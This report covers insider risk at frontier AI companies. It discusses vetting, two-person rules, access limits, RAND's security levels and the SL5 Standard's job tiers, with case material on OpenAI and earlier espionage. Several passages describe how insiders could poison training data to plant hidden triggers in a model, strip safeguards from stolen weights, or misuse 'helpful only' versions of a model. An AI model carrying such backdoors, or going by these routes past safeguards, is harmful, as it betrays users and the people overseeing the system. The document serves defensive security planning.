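# Managing insider risk among staff who control powerful AI systems: screening, two-person rules and rotation

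## What insider risk is and who has control over an AI system

Insider risk is the likelihood and size of the harm that people could do with access their own organisation gave them. An insider is someone who uses that access, deliberately or not, in a way that causes harm, such as a bank clerk who falsifies the ledger or an engineer who leaves a password in a public document. Locks and firewalls do little to stop insiders, who already have valid access and often know where the weak points are.

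The problem has become more serious with the rise of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their employees can copy a model, change how it behaves for everyone who uses it, or switch off the protections that stop it from helping with a crime. These employees hold privileged roles, meaning jobs whose holders can copy, change, deploy or disable an AI system, or give others the power to do so. Custodians hold the most sensitive of these roles, because they have direct access to the model's underlying files or to the keys that protect them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, warns in its *Foundational Security Practices* guidance that a firm's own staff can threaten its security. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI model with access to an organisation's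 systems can also count as an insider, but the insiders discussed here are people.

Definitions of "insider" differ, and the choice affects the statistics. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises organisations on physical and personnel security, for years defined an insider as someone who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. That excluded people who made mistakes. NPSA (2023) then widened the term to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, and kept "insider threat" for those who intend harm or are likely to cause it. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. This report includes accidents, as NPSA's current definition does, but uses "insider" only for people whose access leads to harm.

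Deliberate insiders know that the act is forbidden and do it anyway. Careless insiders mean no harm. *Reducing Insider Risk*, published by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI, now NPSA), attributes their breaches to ignorance of the rules and to work pressure that leads people to skip rules they know. The second group would include an AI researcher who moves a model to an unapproved server because the approved one is slow. Other insiders act for an outsider, who may trick, blackmail or threaten them into giving access.

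Martin and Mercer treat intent and outside influence as separate scales, which helps with this last group. Training and better-designed tools can help an employee who unknowingly falls for a fake call from the IT department, while an employee who is being blackmailed knows what is happening and needs somebody safe to tell. Martin and Mercer regard insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power as the most dangerous, and such powers have better means of finding candidates than they used to. According to INSA, a US association of intelligence and security organisations, the Chinese Communist Party has broken into government and commercial databases to collect people's financial, medical, legal and social media records. Anyone with those records can search them for employees with debts or secrets.

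A person can also change category. NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk* is a study of David Smith, a guard at the British embassy in Berlin who passed information to Russia despite having only low-level access. It describes how money often plays little part when spying begins, but people grow used to the income and carry on after the original grievance has faded.

### What a privileged employee can do

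A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, describes the weights as the product of an AI company's investment in data, algorithms and computing, and warns that a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. The company's filters and account bans do not apply to a stolen copy. A thief could also remove the safeguards trained into the model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and found that some developers had made no public commitment to protect weights against insiders.

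*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research "in minutes". Whether that holds for weights depends on the connection speed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits a second and about 22 hours at a hundred megabits a second.

Research know-how is harder to secure than model weights. As RAND researchers point out in a follow-up report, weights can stay on a few secured servers, but knowledge of how to train a model is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The best-known prosecutions in the field concern this kind of material, including that of a former Google engineer convicted in a US court of stealing AI trade secrets.

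An employee can also tamper with a model while it is being trained. Training data are the text and tasks from which the model learns, and training code is the software that runs the process. Adding harmful material to the data is known as poisoning. It can plant a hidden trigger, so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears and then does what the saboteur wanted. Insiders don't have to break in first, as an outsider would, because they already have the credentials, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) observes. Its examples include press reports of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also lists practice environments, safety tests and the AI systems that grade a model's answers as possible targets. It adds that companies use current models to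 help produce the next generation, so an undetected corruption may be passed on.

Changing a finished model takes less skill. A system prompt is ordinary text containing standing instructions that shape all of a deployed model's answers. Anyone with permission to edit it can alter what millions of people read, and in 2025 xAI reported an unauthorised edit of this kind to its chatbot Grok. Safeguards keep a model from assisting with harm. They consist of training that makes it refuse certain requests and separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. An employee might disable a filter, or might not need to, because versions without safeguards already exist inside the companies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes "helpful only" versions that existed alongside the standard one during training.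 Anthropic used one of them in a trial that measured how much the model helps with virology, a legitimate purpose that requires some staff to have access. One of these employees could put the model to private use, for instance to plan an attack or find flaws in somebody's software, without copying anything.

The last kind of harm is helping third parties gain access. It is one of five categories in NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, alongside disclosure or theft of information, sabotage, violence, and the corruption of processes, which mostly means fraud. At an AI company, an insider could do this just by creating an account or approving a contractor's request. People also accumulate access without any ill intent when they change jobs and keep their old permissions, which security staff call privilege creep.

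These harms differ a good deal in speed, and in whether anybody can undo them:

| Action | How fast the harm comes | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Minutes to a day or so | Nothing reliable: the company cannot recall a copy |
| Altering training data or code | Weeks or months, until the model is in use | Finding the change, then retraining from a clean point |
| Changing a system prompt | Seconds, for every user at once | Restoring the old text; answers already given stay given |
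| Switching off safeguards | Seconds for a filter, longer if the model needs retraining | Switching them on again; dangerous information already released stays out |
| Private use of an unreleased model | Hours or days | Ending the access; the person keeps whatever the model produced |
| Granting access to others | Seconds, with the real harm later | Finding every account and key, including any that the newcomer has created |

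An alarm that sounds within the hour is a decent defence against a rogue prompt, but it does little against someone copying the model, which the company has to prevent beforehand. Tampering with training leaves more time for detection, but that helps only if someone checks for it.

### Motive and timing in past cases

CPNI published its *Insider Data Collection Study* in April 2013, and British writing on insider risk still relies on it. According to Tucker's *Employees asset or threat*, an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing, the study covered over 120 UK cases from a range of industries and the public sector. Most involved disclosure of sensitive information or corruption of a process. Money was the most common motive, followed by ideology, desire for recognition, loyalty to friends, family or country, and revenge.

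The most influential finding is about timing. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a police science magazine about Martin's work, reports that only 6% of the cases were deliberate infiltrations, in which the person took the job in order to do harm. Up to 94% therefore turned after taking the job, depending on whether the researchers could establish everyone's intentions. NPSA describes the majority as self-initiated, meaning that people already in the job saw an opportunity and took it. Most had been with the employer for less than five years. Some stopped or were caught within six months of starting, while others went on for more than five years.

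Employers had often contributed to the problem. NPSA reports that many of the insiders were disaffected to some degree. For some this was the main reason for the act, while others were simply disengaged, and managers had contributed to the disaffection by leaving grievances unresolved. NPSA's *Monitoring and assessment* describes organisations in the study that did not regularly use their own audit tools, and others where one department knew about worrying behaviour and never told the rest.

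These numbers are uncertain because CPNI could only study insiders who had been caught. Schneier (2005), in *Insider Threats*, made the same objection to an earlier US study of attacks on employers' computer systems, pointing out that the researchers saw only the attacks that someone had noticed and that a crashed network is far easier to notice than a theft. The bias probably affects the 6% figure for infiltrators most. A trained agent whom a foreign state has placed in a company will hide better than an angry clerk, so the true share could well be higher.

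The study also used the older definition of an insider, which requires exploitation or the intention of it, so it does not measure how often careless people cause harm. Men were over-represented among the insiders, nearly half the insiders were between 31 and 45, and contractors committed only 7% of the acts. Without knowing how many men, people aged 31 to 45 and contractors those organisations employed, a reader cannot tell whether any of these groups is riskier than the rest. Tucker himself notes that most 40-year-old male graduates who work in security are no threat to anyone.

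*Psychological assessments predict insider threat risk-mitigation measures, but only marginally* gives more recent figures on timing, from the Swedish Armed Forces. It covers 650 people who had passed basic security screening and whose later investigation turned up warning signs serious enough to need a formal decision. For 289 of them (44%), the signs dated from before their psychological assessment, by about three years on average. For the other 361 (56%), the signs appeared about four years after it on average. The split looks so different from CPNI's mainly because these figures count warning signs rather than harmful acts. Few people seem to arrive with a plan to do harm, but a fair number may arrive with problems that later make harm more likely.

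Staff departures are also risky. Infosecurity Magazine reported on a study of people who stole intellectual property from their employers. More than half took the data within 30 days of their departure, usually to start a new job or a business. Outsiders had recruited about a fifth of them.

None of these samples comes from a frontier AI company. Fraud in customer service departments is probably a poor guide to who would copy a model. Ideology may matter more at companies where many employees hold strong views about whether the technology should exist, but there are too few public cases to check.

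### Measures before, during and around trust

If most insiders turn after they are hired, a company cannot manage insider risk only at the hiring stage. Martin organised his 2024 book *Insider Risk and Personnel Security* around a division that follows from this, and he and Mercer summarise that division in their paper.

An organisation takes pre-trust measures before it decides to trust a person. The main one is vetting, which means checking someone's identity documents, criminal record, education and past jobs, and sometimes looking for money troubles or links to hostile groups. A strict regime may add a psychological evaluation, a written test and a clinical interview to help judge whether someone is fit for a sensitive role.

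In-trust measures apply once a person has access. They include software that flags unusual activity, confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns, and what Martin calls aftercare, meaning help for people whose problems might otherwise lead them to cause harm. Continuous evaluation is the general name for checks that continue after access is granted. Two-person rules and rotating staff out of sensitive jobs are also in-trust measures, but they limit what any one person can do, whether or not anyone has doubts about that person.

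Foundations are the organisation-wide arrangements, chiefly governance and culture, that the other two groups depend on. A reporting line is useless if staff expect to be punished for using it, as is an alert that nobody has the authority to act on. The CPNI cases where one department did not share its concerns were failures of these foundations.

The division sorts measures but provides no evidence that any of them works. Martin and Mercer call the evidence base on insider risk "flimsy", for humans as well as for AI, and say that many established practices in personnel security have limited empirical support.

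### Where the methods came from

Most of these practices developed in three fields, usually after something had gone wrong or because a mistake would have been catastrophic. The best-known scheme is the one the US military built for nuclear weapons. From the early 1960s the Defense Department certified the staff who handled the weapons and kept reviewing those staff for as long as they did the work, an arrangement now known as a personnel reliability programme. The armed forces also relied on two-person control, under which it takes two authorised people to complete a critical action.

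Biological laboratories adopted such schemes much later. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked with the bacterium at an Army laboratory. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial. US rules now require laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards.

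Banks learned to limit insider risk from experience with fraud. Separation of duties, which means splitting a process so that no one person holds all its steps, is an old accounting practice. The collapse of Barings Bank in 1995 is the textbook example of what can happen without it. Nick Leeson traded for the bank in Singapore and also controlled the office that recorded the trades, so he could hide his losses. Bank supervisors also favour enforced absence, a required period away during which the employee has no access and someone else does the job, because many frauds need daily attention from the person running them. The U.S. Secret Service's *Insider Threat Study*, carried out with Carnegie Mellon University, was the first large US study of insiders who misused computer systems, and its first report, published in August 2004, covered banking and finance.

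The three fields resemble an AI company in different ways. A warhead is a single object, and guards notice when it is gone. A scientist can take a trace of a bacterial culture and grow more elsewhere while the original stays in the freezer. Copying model weights is much more like taking the culture. A false ledger entry leaves a record, and the bank can usually reverse it, as a company can reverse a change to a system prompt. Soldiers on nuclear duty accept close scrutiny of their private lives as part of military service, while AI researchers are civilians who can leave for a competitor if they find the scrutiny unbearable.

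## Deciding which jobs need extra protection

Close scrutiny can drive staff away, so a company has reason to reserve it for the jobs that need it. The organisation chart is a poor guide to which jobs those are. For example, a junior engineer who runs the backups may be able to copy a model that the head of research cannot.

### Finding out who can do what

Deciding which jobs need extra protection starts with a list of what the company has to protect. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) names four kinds of asset: models above a capability threshold that the company sets, research and software that would help someone else build a comparable model, the data that go into a model, and the model's outputs, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. The list also needs to include the harmful actions that each asset allows, such as copying the weights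 or editing the system prompt.

For each action, the company then finds everyone who could complete it alone, including people who aren't on the official permission list. An administrator who can add herself to the group that reads the weights counts, as do contractors who maintain the storage and people who can edit the code that checks permissions. Many companies also keep emergency accounts that bypass the usual approvals so that engineers can fix an outage at night, and anyone who can get those credentials counts too. RAND advises companies to search their networks for stray copies of the weights, because researchers sometimes copy a model to another server for convenience. Each copy has its own set of people who can open it.

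AI assistants make it harder to decide which jobs need extra protection. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an internal tool with broad access to a company's code might show employees material they aren't authorised to see. Everyone who can question the assistant therefore has in effect the same access as the assistant. A company can check its inventory of who has access by having outside testers try to reach the weights from an ordinary employee's account, which RAND recommends for any system meant to withstand insiders.

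The next step is to remove access that nobody needs. This should come before any grading, since each permission removed may spare someone a vetting interview. RAND recommends that permissions lapse unless someone renews them. This works better than a yearly review in which a busy manager approves the whole list, because permissions expire if the manager neglects them.

The company then grades the jobs that remain. US government agencies have long done something similar. The federal regulation *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* (eCFR) requires them to place each national security job at one of three levels, according to the damage its holder could do. An AI company could grade each job by the worst action its holder can complete alone and by how hard that action is to undo. Someone who can copy the weights would then rank above someone who can edit a system prompt,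 but both would rank well above most staff.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of security at AI companies use a scale from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are each defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. Each level adds requirements to those of the level below.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | What RAND recommends on insiders |
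|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Limit access to the relevant groups of employees and log it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | No specific defence, though the company often removes unneeded permissions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Caps on the number of people with access, restricted interfaces, background checks, an insider threat programme |
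| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | A personnel reliability programme for people with direct access to the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody handles the system alone, and protection matches that for top-secret material |

RAND's scale includes insiders only from SL3 up, though RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. SL3 covers insiders such as a disgruntled employee or an industrial spy. An employee working for a capable intelligence service is harder to defend against and belongs with the attackers at SL4 and SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, judges the security of frontier AI companies to be broadly equivalent to SL3, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* finds that current best practice does not reach SL5.

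At SL3, RAND recommends that at most 20 people be able to copy the weights, at most 50 have direct access to them on an isolated network, and at most 100 be able to run their own code on them through a channel that limits what comes out. Everyone else uses the model by sending it text and reading its answers.

The output limit lets researchers work with a model's weights without being able to steal them. Researchers upload code to the server that holds the model, the code runs there, and only a small amount of data can leave. RAND suggests an allowance of 1 gigabyte a month per person, at which rate one person would need 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND advises companies to plan as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is, because a thief can store the weights less precisely, or take only part of them, and still have something useful. At a tenth of the size, copying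 the model would take a little over eight years.

RAND also describes interfaces that offer only a few functions, all checked by the security team. A function that returns a single weight on request may look harmless, but it fails the check because someone could run it repeatedly to extract all the weights. For work that needs more freedom, RAND suggests a room of computers with no outside connections, where staff can use the weights however they like but cannot carry storage devices in or out.

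The numbers are expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, two of them specialists in insider threats. The interviewees disagreed most sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to "the low tens", while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks better interfaces make the choice easier, because researchers who never need to see the weights lose little when the company removes their access.

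The scale also leaves out sabotage. RAND limited the 2024 report to theft of weights, so a company that grades jobs only by access to weights will underestimate the risk from staff who prepare training data or maintain the safety filters.

### The SL5 Standard's five tiers

RAND's levels grade a whole system, while the SL5 Standard, named after RAND's highest level, also grades individual jobs. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that publishes it, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The March 2026 text is version 0.1 and is not binding. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI are listed as contributors, with a note that this does not mean they endorse all of it.

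Thiergart and colleagues propose that a company assign every job one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, and review the assignment each year and whenever the duties change. The level depends on the job's access to the protected models and to the infrastructure that secures them. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians, each confined to a compartment of the work. A companion document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework, defines the exact boundaries between the levels. The example jobs in this table do not come from the standard.

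| Tier | What the employee agrees to | A job that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | A standard confidentiality agreement, and acknowledgement of monitoring | Recruiter |
| SenL-2 | The same | Engineer on a customer product |
| SenL-3 | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | Researcher who knows unpublished training methods |
| SenL-4 | Also to give notice of travel and acknowledge that critical actions need two people | Engineer who maintains the access system |
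| SenL-5 | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving | Holder of the keys to the weights |

Employees sign again every year and whenever their tier changes or the company rescreens them. Vetting and monitoring also become stricter with each tier.

The obligations from SenL-3 upwards extend to life outside work, and each addresses a way an outsider might gain influence over an employee. An outsider can disguise a payment as wages from a second job. A trip abroad puts the employee within reach of a foreign intelligence service that may want to recruit or threaten them. In California, where many of the companies are based, the hardest obligations to enforce are those that apply after an employee leaves, because the state voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A company there would have to rely on narrower promises, such as continued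 secrecy.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, and 240 people are on the permission list to read the weights of its best model. In the inventory, the company finds 60 more who could get access, mostly administrators who could grant it to themselves, contractors who run the storage and people with emergency accounts. That makes 300 people, or 7.5% of the company.

The company asks each of the 300 people with access to the weights what they use it for. Eighty no longer use it and kept it from an earlier project. Another 110 need only the model's answers. For 38 administrators and contractors, the company can rebuild the tools so that these staff can maintain the storage without being able to open the files. Sixty researchers need to run experiments on the weights, and they get an interface with an output limit. The last 12 become custodians. The result is within RAND's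 caps, and the number of custodians would satisfy the experts who wanted it in the low tens.

If each person who can copy the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal them in any given year, the chance that at least one of 300 such people tries is about 3% a year and 14% over five years. With 12 people, it is about 0.12% a year and 0.6% over five years. Nobody knows the true rate, but cutting access from 300 people to 12 reduces the risk about 25-fold as long as the rate is small and doesn't change when fewer people have access.

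Each person's risk may rise, because a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights would concentrate on these 12 people, who would also be easier to identify. If this made each of them ten times likelier to turn or give in to pressure, the total yearly risk would be 1.2%, still less than half of what it was. Having fewer accounts also leaves fewer passwords for an outside hacker to steal.

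The 60 researchers remain a risk, though theft by a few of them would be slow. RAND cautiously assumes that a usable copy of a one-terabyte model could be as small as 100 gigabytes. At a gigabyte a month each, five researchers working together would need 20 months to extract that much, but a hacker who controlled all 60 accounts would need less than two. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total taken out through all the accounts. RAND's example is 1% of the size of the weights per year, or 10 gigabytes for this model. A thief would then need ten years, but each researcher's share would fall to about 14 megabytes a month. That is plenty for text and charts, but very little for anyone who studies a model's internal activity in bulk.

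RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for everyone with access to the weights, which would mean 600 screenings a year before the change and 144 after it. But the company also has to build and maintain the interface and staff the custodian role. If two custodians must be on duty at all hours, the role takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness. Twelve custodians is close to the minimum, and two resignations in the same month would be a serious problem.

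Most of the 228 people who lose access would barely notice, but the restrictions would slow down the 60 researchers among them. RAND points out that many existing workflows and tools, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals, need full access to the weights, so somebody has to rebuild those tools. If the restrictions took four hours a week from each researcher, the company would lose the equivalent of six full-time researchers. That average could be misleading, because a day's delay in diagnosing a failing training run may do more harm than months of small irritations.

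The same company would find the SL5 Standard much harder to meet. The standard puts every computer that can reach a protected model, including researchers' workstations, inside specially built secure areas. Anyone below SenL-5 needs a SenL-5 escort to enter, so the 12 custodians would spend their days escorting 60 researchers. The obvious solution is to raise most of the researchers to SenL-5, but about 70 people would then be under the strictest vetting and the restrictions on later work, and most of them would never handle a key, even though the standard reserves that tier for custodians.

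### Access inside OpenAI

OpenAI's internal access has had more public attention than any other company's, and accounts from 2025 and 2026 differ. The 2025 reports describe a clampdown. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, the company had adopted "information tenting", in which only people formally admitted to a project may see or discuss its work. Staff developed sensitive models, including the reasoning model o1, on offline systems. City AM reports that this frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but gives no measure of the delay. It also describes concern about xenophobia in high-trust jobs at technology companies, where many employees are of Asian descent. That concern is a good reason to set a job's restrictions before considering who holds it.

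In late 2026 NDTV carried a Reuters investigation that described much looser access at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that it kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation had been on Slack and GitHub. The repository's size and disorder may once have given some protection, but an AI agent can now search it. Employees had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

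OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. It said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One source said that in August a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

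The two accounts are compatible. A company can restrict access to a few projects and leave the rest open, and OpenAI's reply mostly concerns what the shared repository leaves out. If the reply is accurate, the broad access exposed research know-how more than model weights. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either account.

A criminal case from October 2026 shows why the inventory should include AI assistants. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, the engineer also searched an AI tool provided to employees and found internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If the allegations are true, the engineer found those documents without having to break into anything.

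Specialists, too, disagree about whether tighter compartments are worth the delay. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little friction from an informal rule that teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, but a noticeable loss of productivity from formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements. At the strictest level, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments, which is awkward because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas. The specialists consulted for the paper mostly agreed that strong measures were needed and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the expense. Only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research, so the estimates of lost productivity came mainly from people who would not bear the loss.

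### What the law requires

Legal duties are much less detailed than these voluntary schemes. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the Code's measures depend on a "Security Goal" set by the company, and include protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insider threats. The Code's security appendix calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, the ability to read or change unreleased weights. It also calls for training in recognising and reporting insider threats, and for a limit on how many people can access the weights without going through a hardened interface.

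The Code does not give a number for that limit, so 300 people might be acceptable if the company could justify having that many. Signing the Code is optional, and a company may prove compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, works mainly through disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that they must also assess and manage catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. The law lets developers choose their own measures. The same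 paper analyses a lab that reviews its internal risks under SB 53 but designed its security to resist only unsophisticated insiders.

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, covers AI security. *AI Security Priorities* refers to it as Section 1627. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it as an order to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems that the Defense Department buys. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the department must weigh the cost of those requirements against their benefit, and the section applies mainly to the government. It would affect AI companies through defence contracts, where *AI Security Priorities* expects such a framework to cover insider threats. A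 company that sells nothing to the department has no duties under the section.

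## Checking a person's background before giving access

Once a company has graded its jobs, it can match the depth of vetting to each grade. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that most staff need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who work with unreleased models would have their foreign ties examined more closely. The few who could move the weights or disable safeguards would get the most rigorous scrutiny, and a custodian would go through all the steps below.

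### Proving who the applicant is

Vetting starts with identity, because a criminal record check on a stolen name returns the real owner's record. *AI Security Priorities* describes how North Korean operatives have won IT jobs at US companies with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the employer's computers running so that a worker abroad seems to log in from an American address. AI companies attract similar applicants. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told US regulators that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

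The ordinary US check would not stop a careful impostor. Employers must complete Form I-9, which records that a new hire may work in the country, and many compare it with government records through E-Verify. INSA's *Safeguarding National Security by Strengthening Identity Verification Procedures* (2026) notes that E-Verify does not require anyone to compare the photo on an identity document with other official records, so an impostor could put their own photo on a genuine licence. Employers may also inspect documents over a video call without having to confirm that the face on the screen is real. They may instead appoint an agent to inspect the documents, and that agent could be an accomplice.

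For sensitive jobs, INSA recommends using fingerprints, face recognition or voice analysis, and checking how long the applicant's phone number and internet address have existed. Anything less than 30 days old would get closer review. This would flag many honest people, including most researchers who have just moved to the country, so a flag should lead to a conversation, not a rejection. INSA also suggests rechecking employment and income records periodically, since overlapping jobs under one name can reveal a stolen identity. Custodians work on site, so the company can insist on meeting them in person and seeing their original documents.

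### Records, money and outside interests

Investigators next confirm degrees and past jobs, preferably through contact details they have found themselves, and search court records. California employers generally have to make a conditional job offer before they ask about convictions. Most commercial checks end with these steps. They catch applicants who invent a degree or hide a fraud conviction, but a spy with a good career would pass. The OpenAI engineer federal agents arrested in October 2026 had previously worked at Meta, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026).

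US government applicants for a security clearance fill in the SF-86, a long disclosure form that covers topics such as past addresses, relatives, foreign travel, debts and drug use. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, proposes a "Private SF-86" for every employee, which the company would verify using only sources that a private employer may lawfully use. The form gives investigators specific claims to check, and lying on it is a reason to refuse access.

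Extending the form to every tier is hard to justify. A recruiter with ordinary corporate access would have to disclose as much as a custodian, and the company would hold files on all its staff's debts and foreign relatives. Such files are valuable to spies. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken the background investigation records of 21.5 million people. A shorter form for the lower tiers would expose fewer people to a similar theft.

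Financial checks look for debts that might make a bribe tempting and for wealth that a salary doesn't explain. California lets employers use credit reports only for certain jobs, but these include jobs with access to trade secrets, so a company could check the staff who control its AI systems.

Staff can easily hide outside interests from an employer that asks about them only once. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) recounts that a Google engineer, later convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, received an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up within weeks of the first theft. The engineer also founded and ran a second company in China. Prosecutors said the engineer told Google about neither. Google discovered one of them three days after the engineer resigned, when it learned of a presentation at an investor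 conference in Beijing. Vetting at hiring could not have found the job offer, which came later, but a repeat search of company registers and conference programmes might have found the engineer's public role.

### Foreign contacts, interviews and the decision

US arms export rules already include a test for foreign ties. They tell companies to look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Investigators can check some of this against public records, but they must rely on the applicant's honesty for much of it.

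Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). The royal allegedly kept trying to recruit the engineer for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and the engineer allegedly replied that leaving would have to wait until some company stock vested. An employer cannot read private messages, but a form asking about contact with foreign officials would at least have forced the engineer to choose between reporting the contact and lying about it.

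How often the company repeats the screening also matters. Thiergart and colleagues propose rescreening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest, and whenever someone moves to a higher tier or monitoring raises a concern. The engineer joined in July 2025, and someone hid the recording device on about 28 September 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On the proposed schedule, a custodian in the highest tier hired in the same month would have been rescreened in August 2026, weeks before the device was hidden. An employee in the lowest tier would not have been due for rescreening until January 2027.

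For the top two tiers, the standard adds interviews with the employee and with referees. The interviewer can go through the form line by line, ask about gaps and let the person explain anything that looks bad. Applicants choose friendly referees, so a good interviewer asks each referee to name someone else who worked with the person. Questions about specific events, such as "Did they ever work around a security rule?", get more useful answers than questions about character, such as "Are they trustworthy?" Many US employers will confirm only job titles and dates, so the interviewer may have to find former colleagues who are willing to talk.

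Whoever then decides on access should use criteria that the company wrote before it saw the applicant's file. Just Security suggests adapting SEAD-4, the US government's guidelines for clearance decisions, which cover concerns including foreign influence, foreign preference and financial problems. The guidelines also list circumstances that reduce a concern. Suppose two applicants each owe $80,000. One ran up the debt through illness, declared it and is paying it off, while the other left it off the form. The guidelines treat the second applicant as a much greater worry, whereas a simple debt limit would exclude both. Written criteria also give a rejected applicant something specific to dispute. The hiring manager shouldn't make the decision, because they want the vacancy filled.

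Deep checks can take months, and few teams will want to wait. The SL5 Standard permits provisional access while vetting continues, if the company adds other controls to make up for the missing checks. A researcher could start on published models, and a future custodian could practise the procedures on a system with dummy files. The main danger is that nobody gets around to ending the provisional access, which an expiry date would prevent.

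### What a private employer cannot see

A company cannot just buy government clearances for its custodians. As RAND explains, applicants must need classified information for their work and have a government agency sponsor them. Model weights belong to a private company and are not normally classified, so guarding them is not enough to qualify someone for a clearance.

| | Private vetting on the SL5 model | US security clearance |
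|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Anyone the company chooses | People with a need for classified information and a sponsoring agency |
| Foreign ties | The applicant's own answers and lawful private sources | The same, plus records held by government agencies |
| Personal contact | Interviews, at the top two tiers | Interviews and fingerprints, sometimes a polygraph test |
| Lying on the form | Refusal or dismissal | Possible prosecution as well |

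*AI Security Priorities* concludes that commercial checks cannot identify contacts with foreign intelligence, or vulnerability to blackmail or coercion. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a consultant listed as an applicant's business contact works for a foreign spy service, but the company would not. A clearance investigation also covers mental health treatment, which US disability law restricts private employers from asking about.

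AI companies have tried to narrow the gap by hiring former government staff. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. These recruits know how to recognize an approach by a foreign intelligence service, but they cannot bring their old agencies' files with them.

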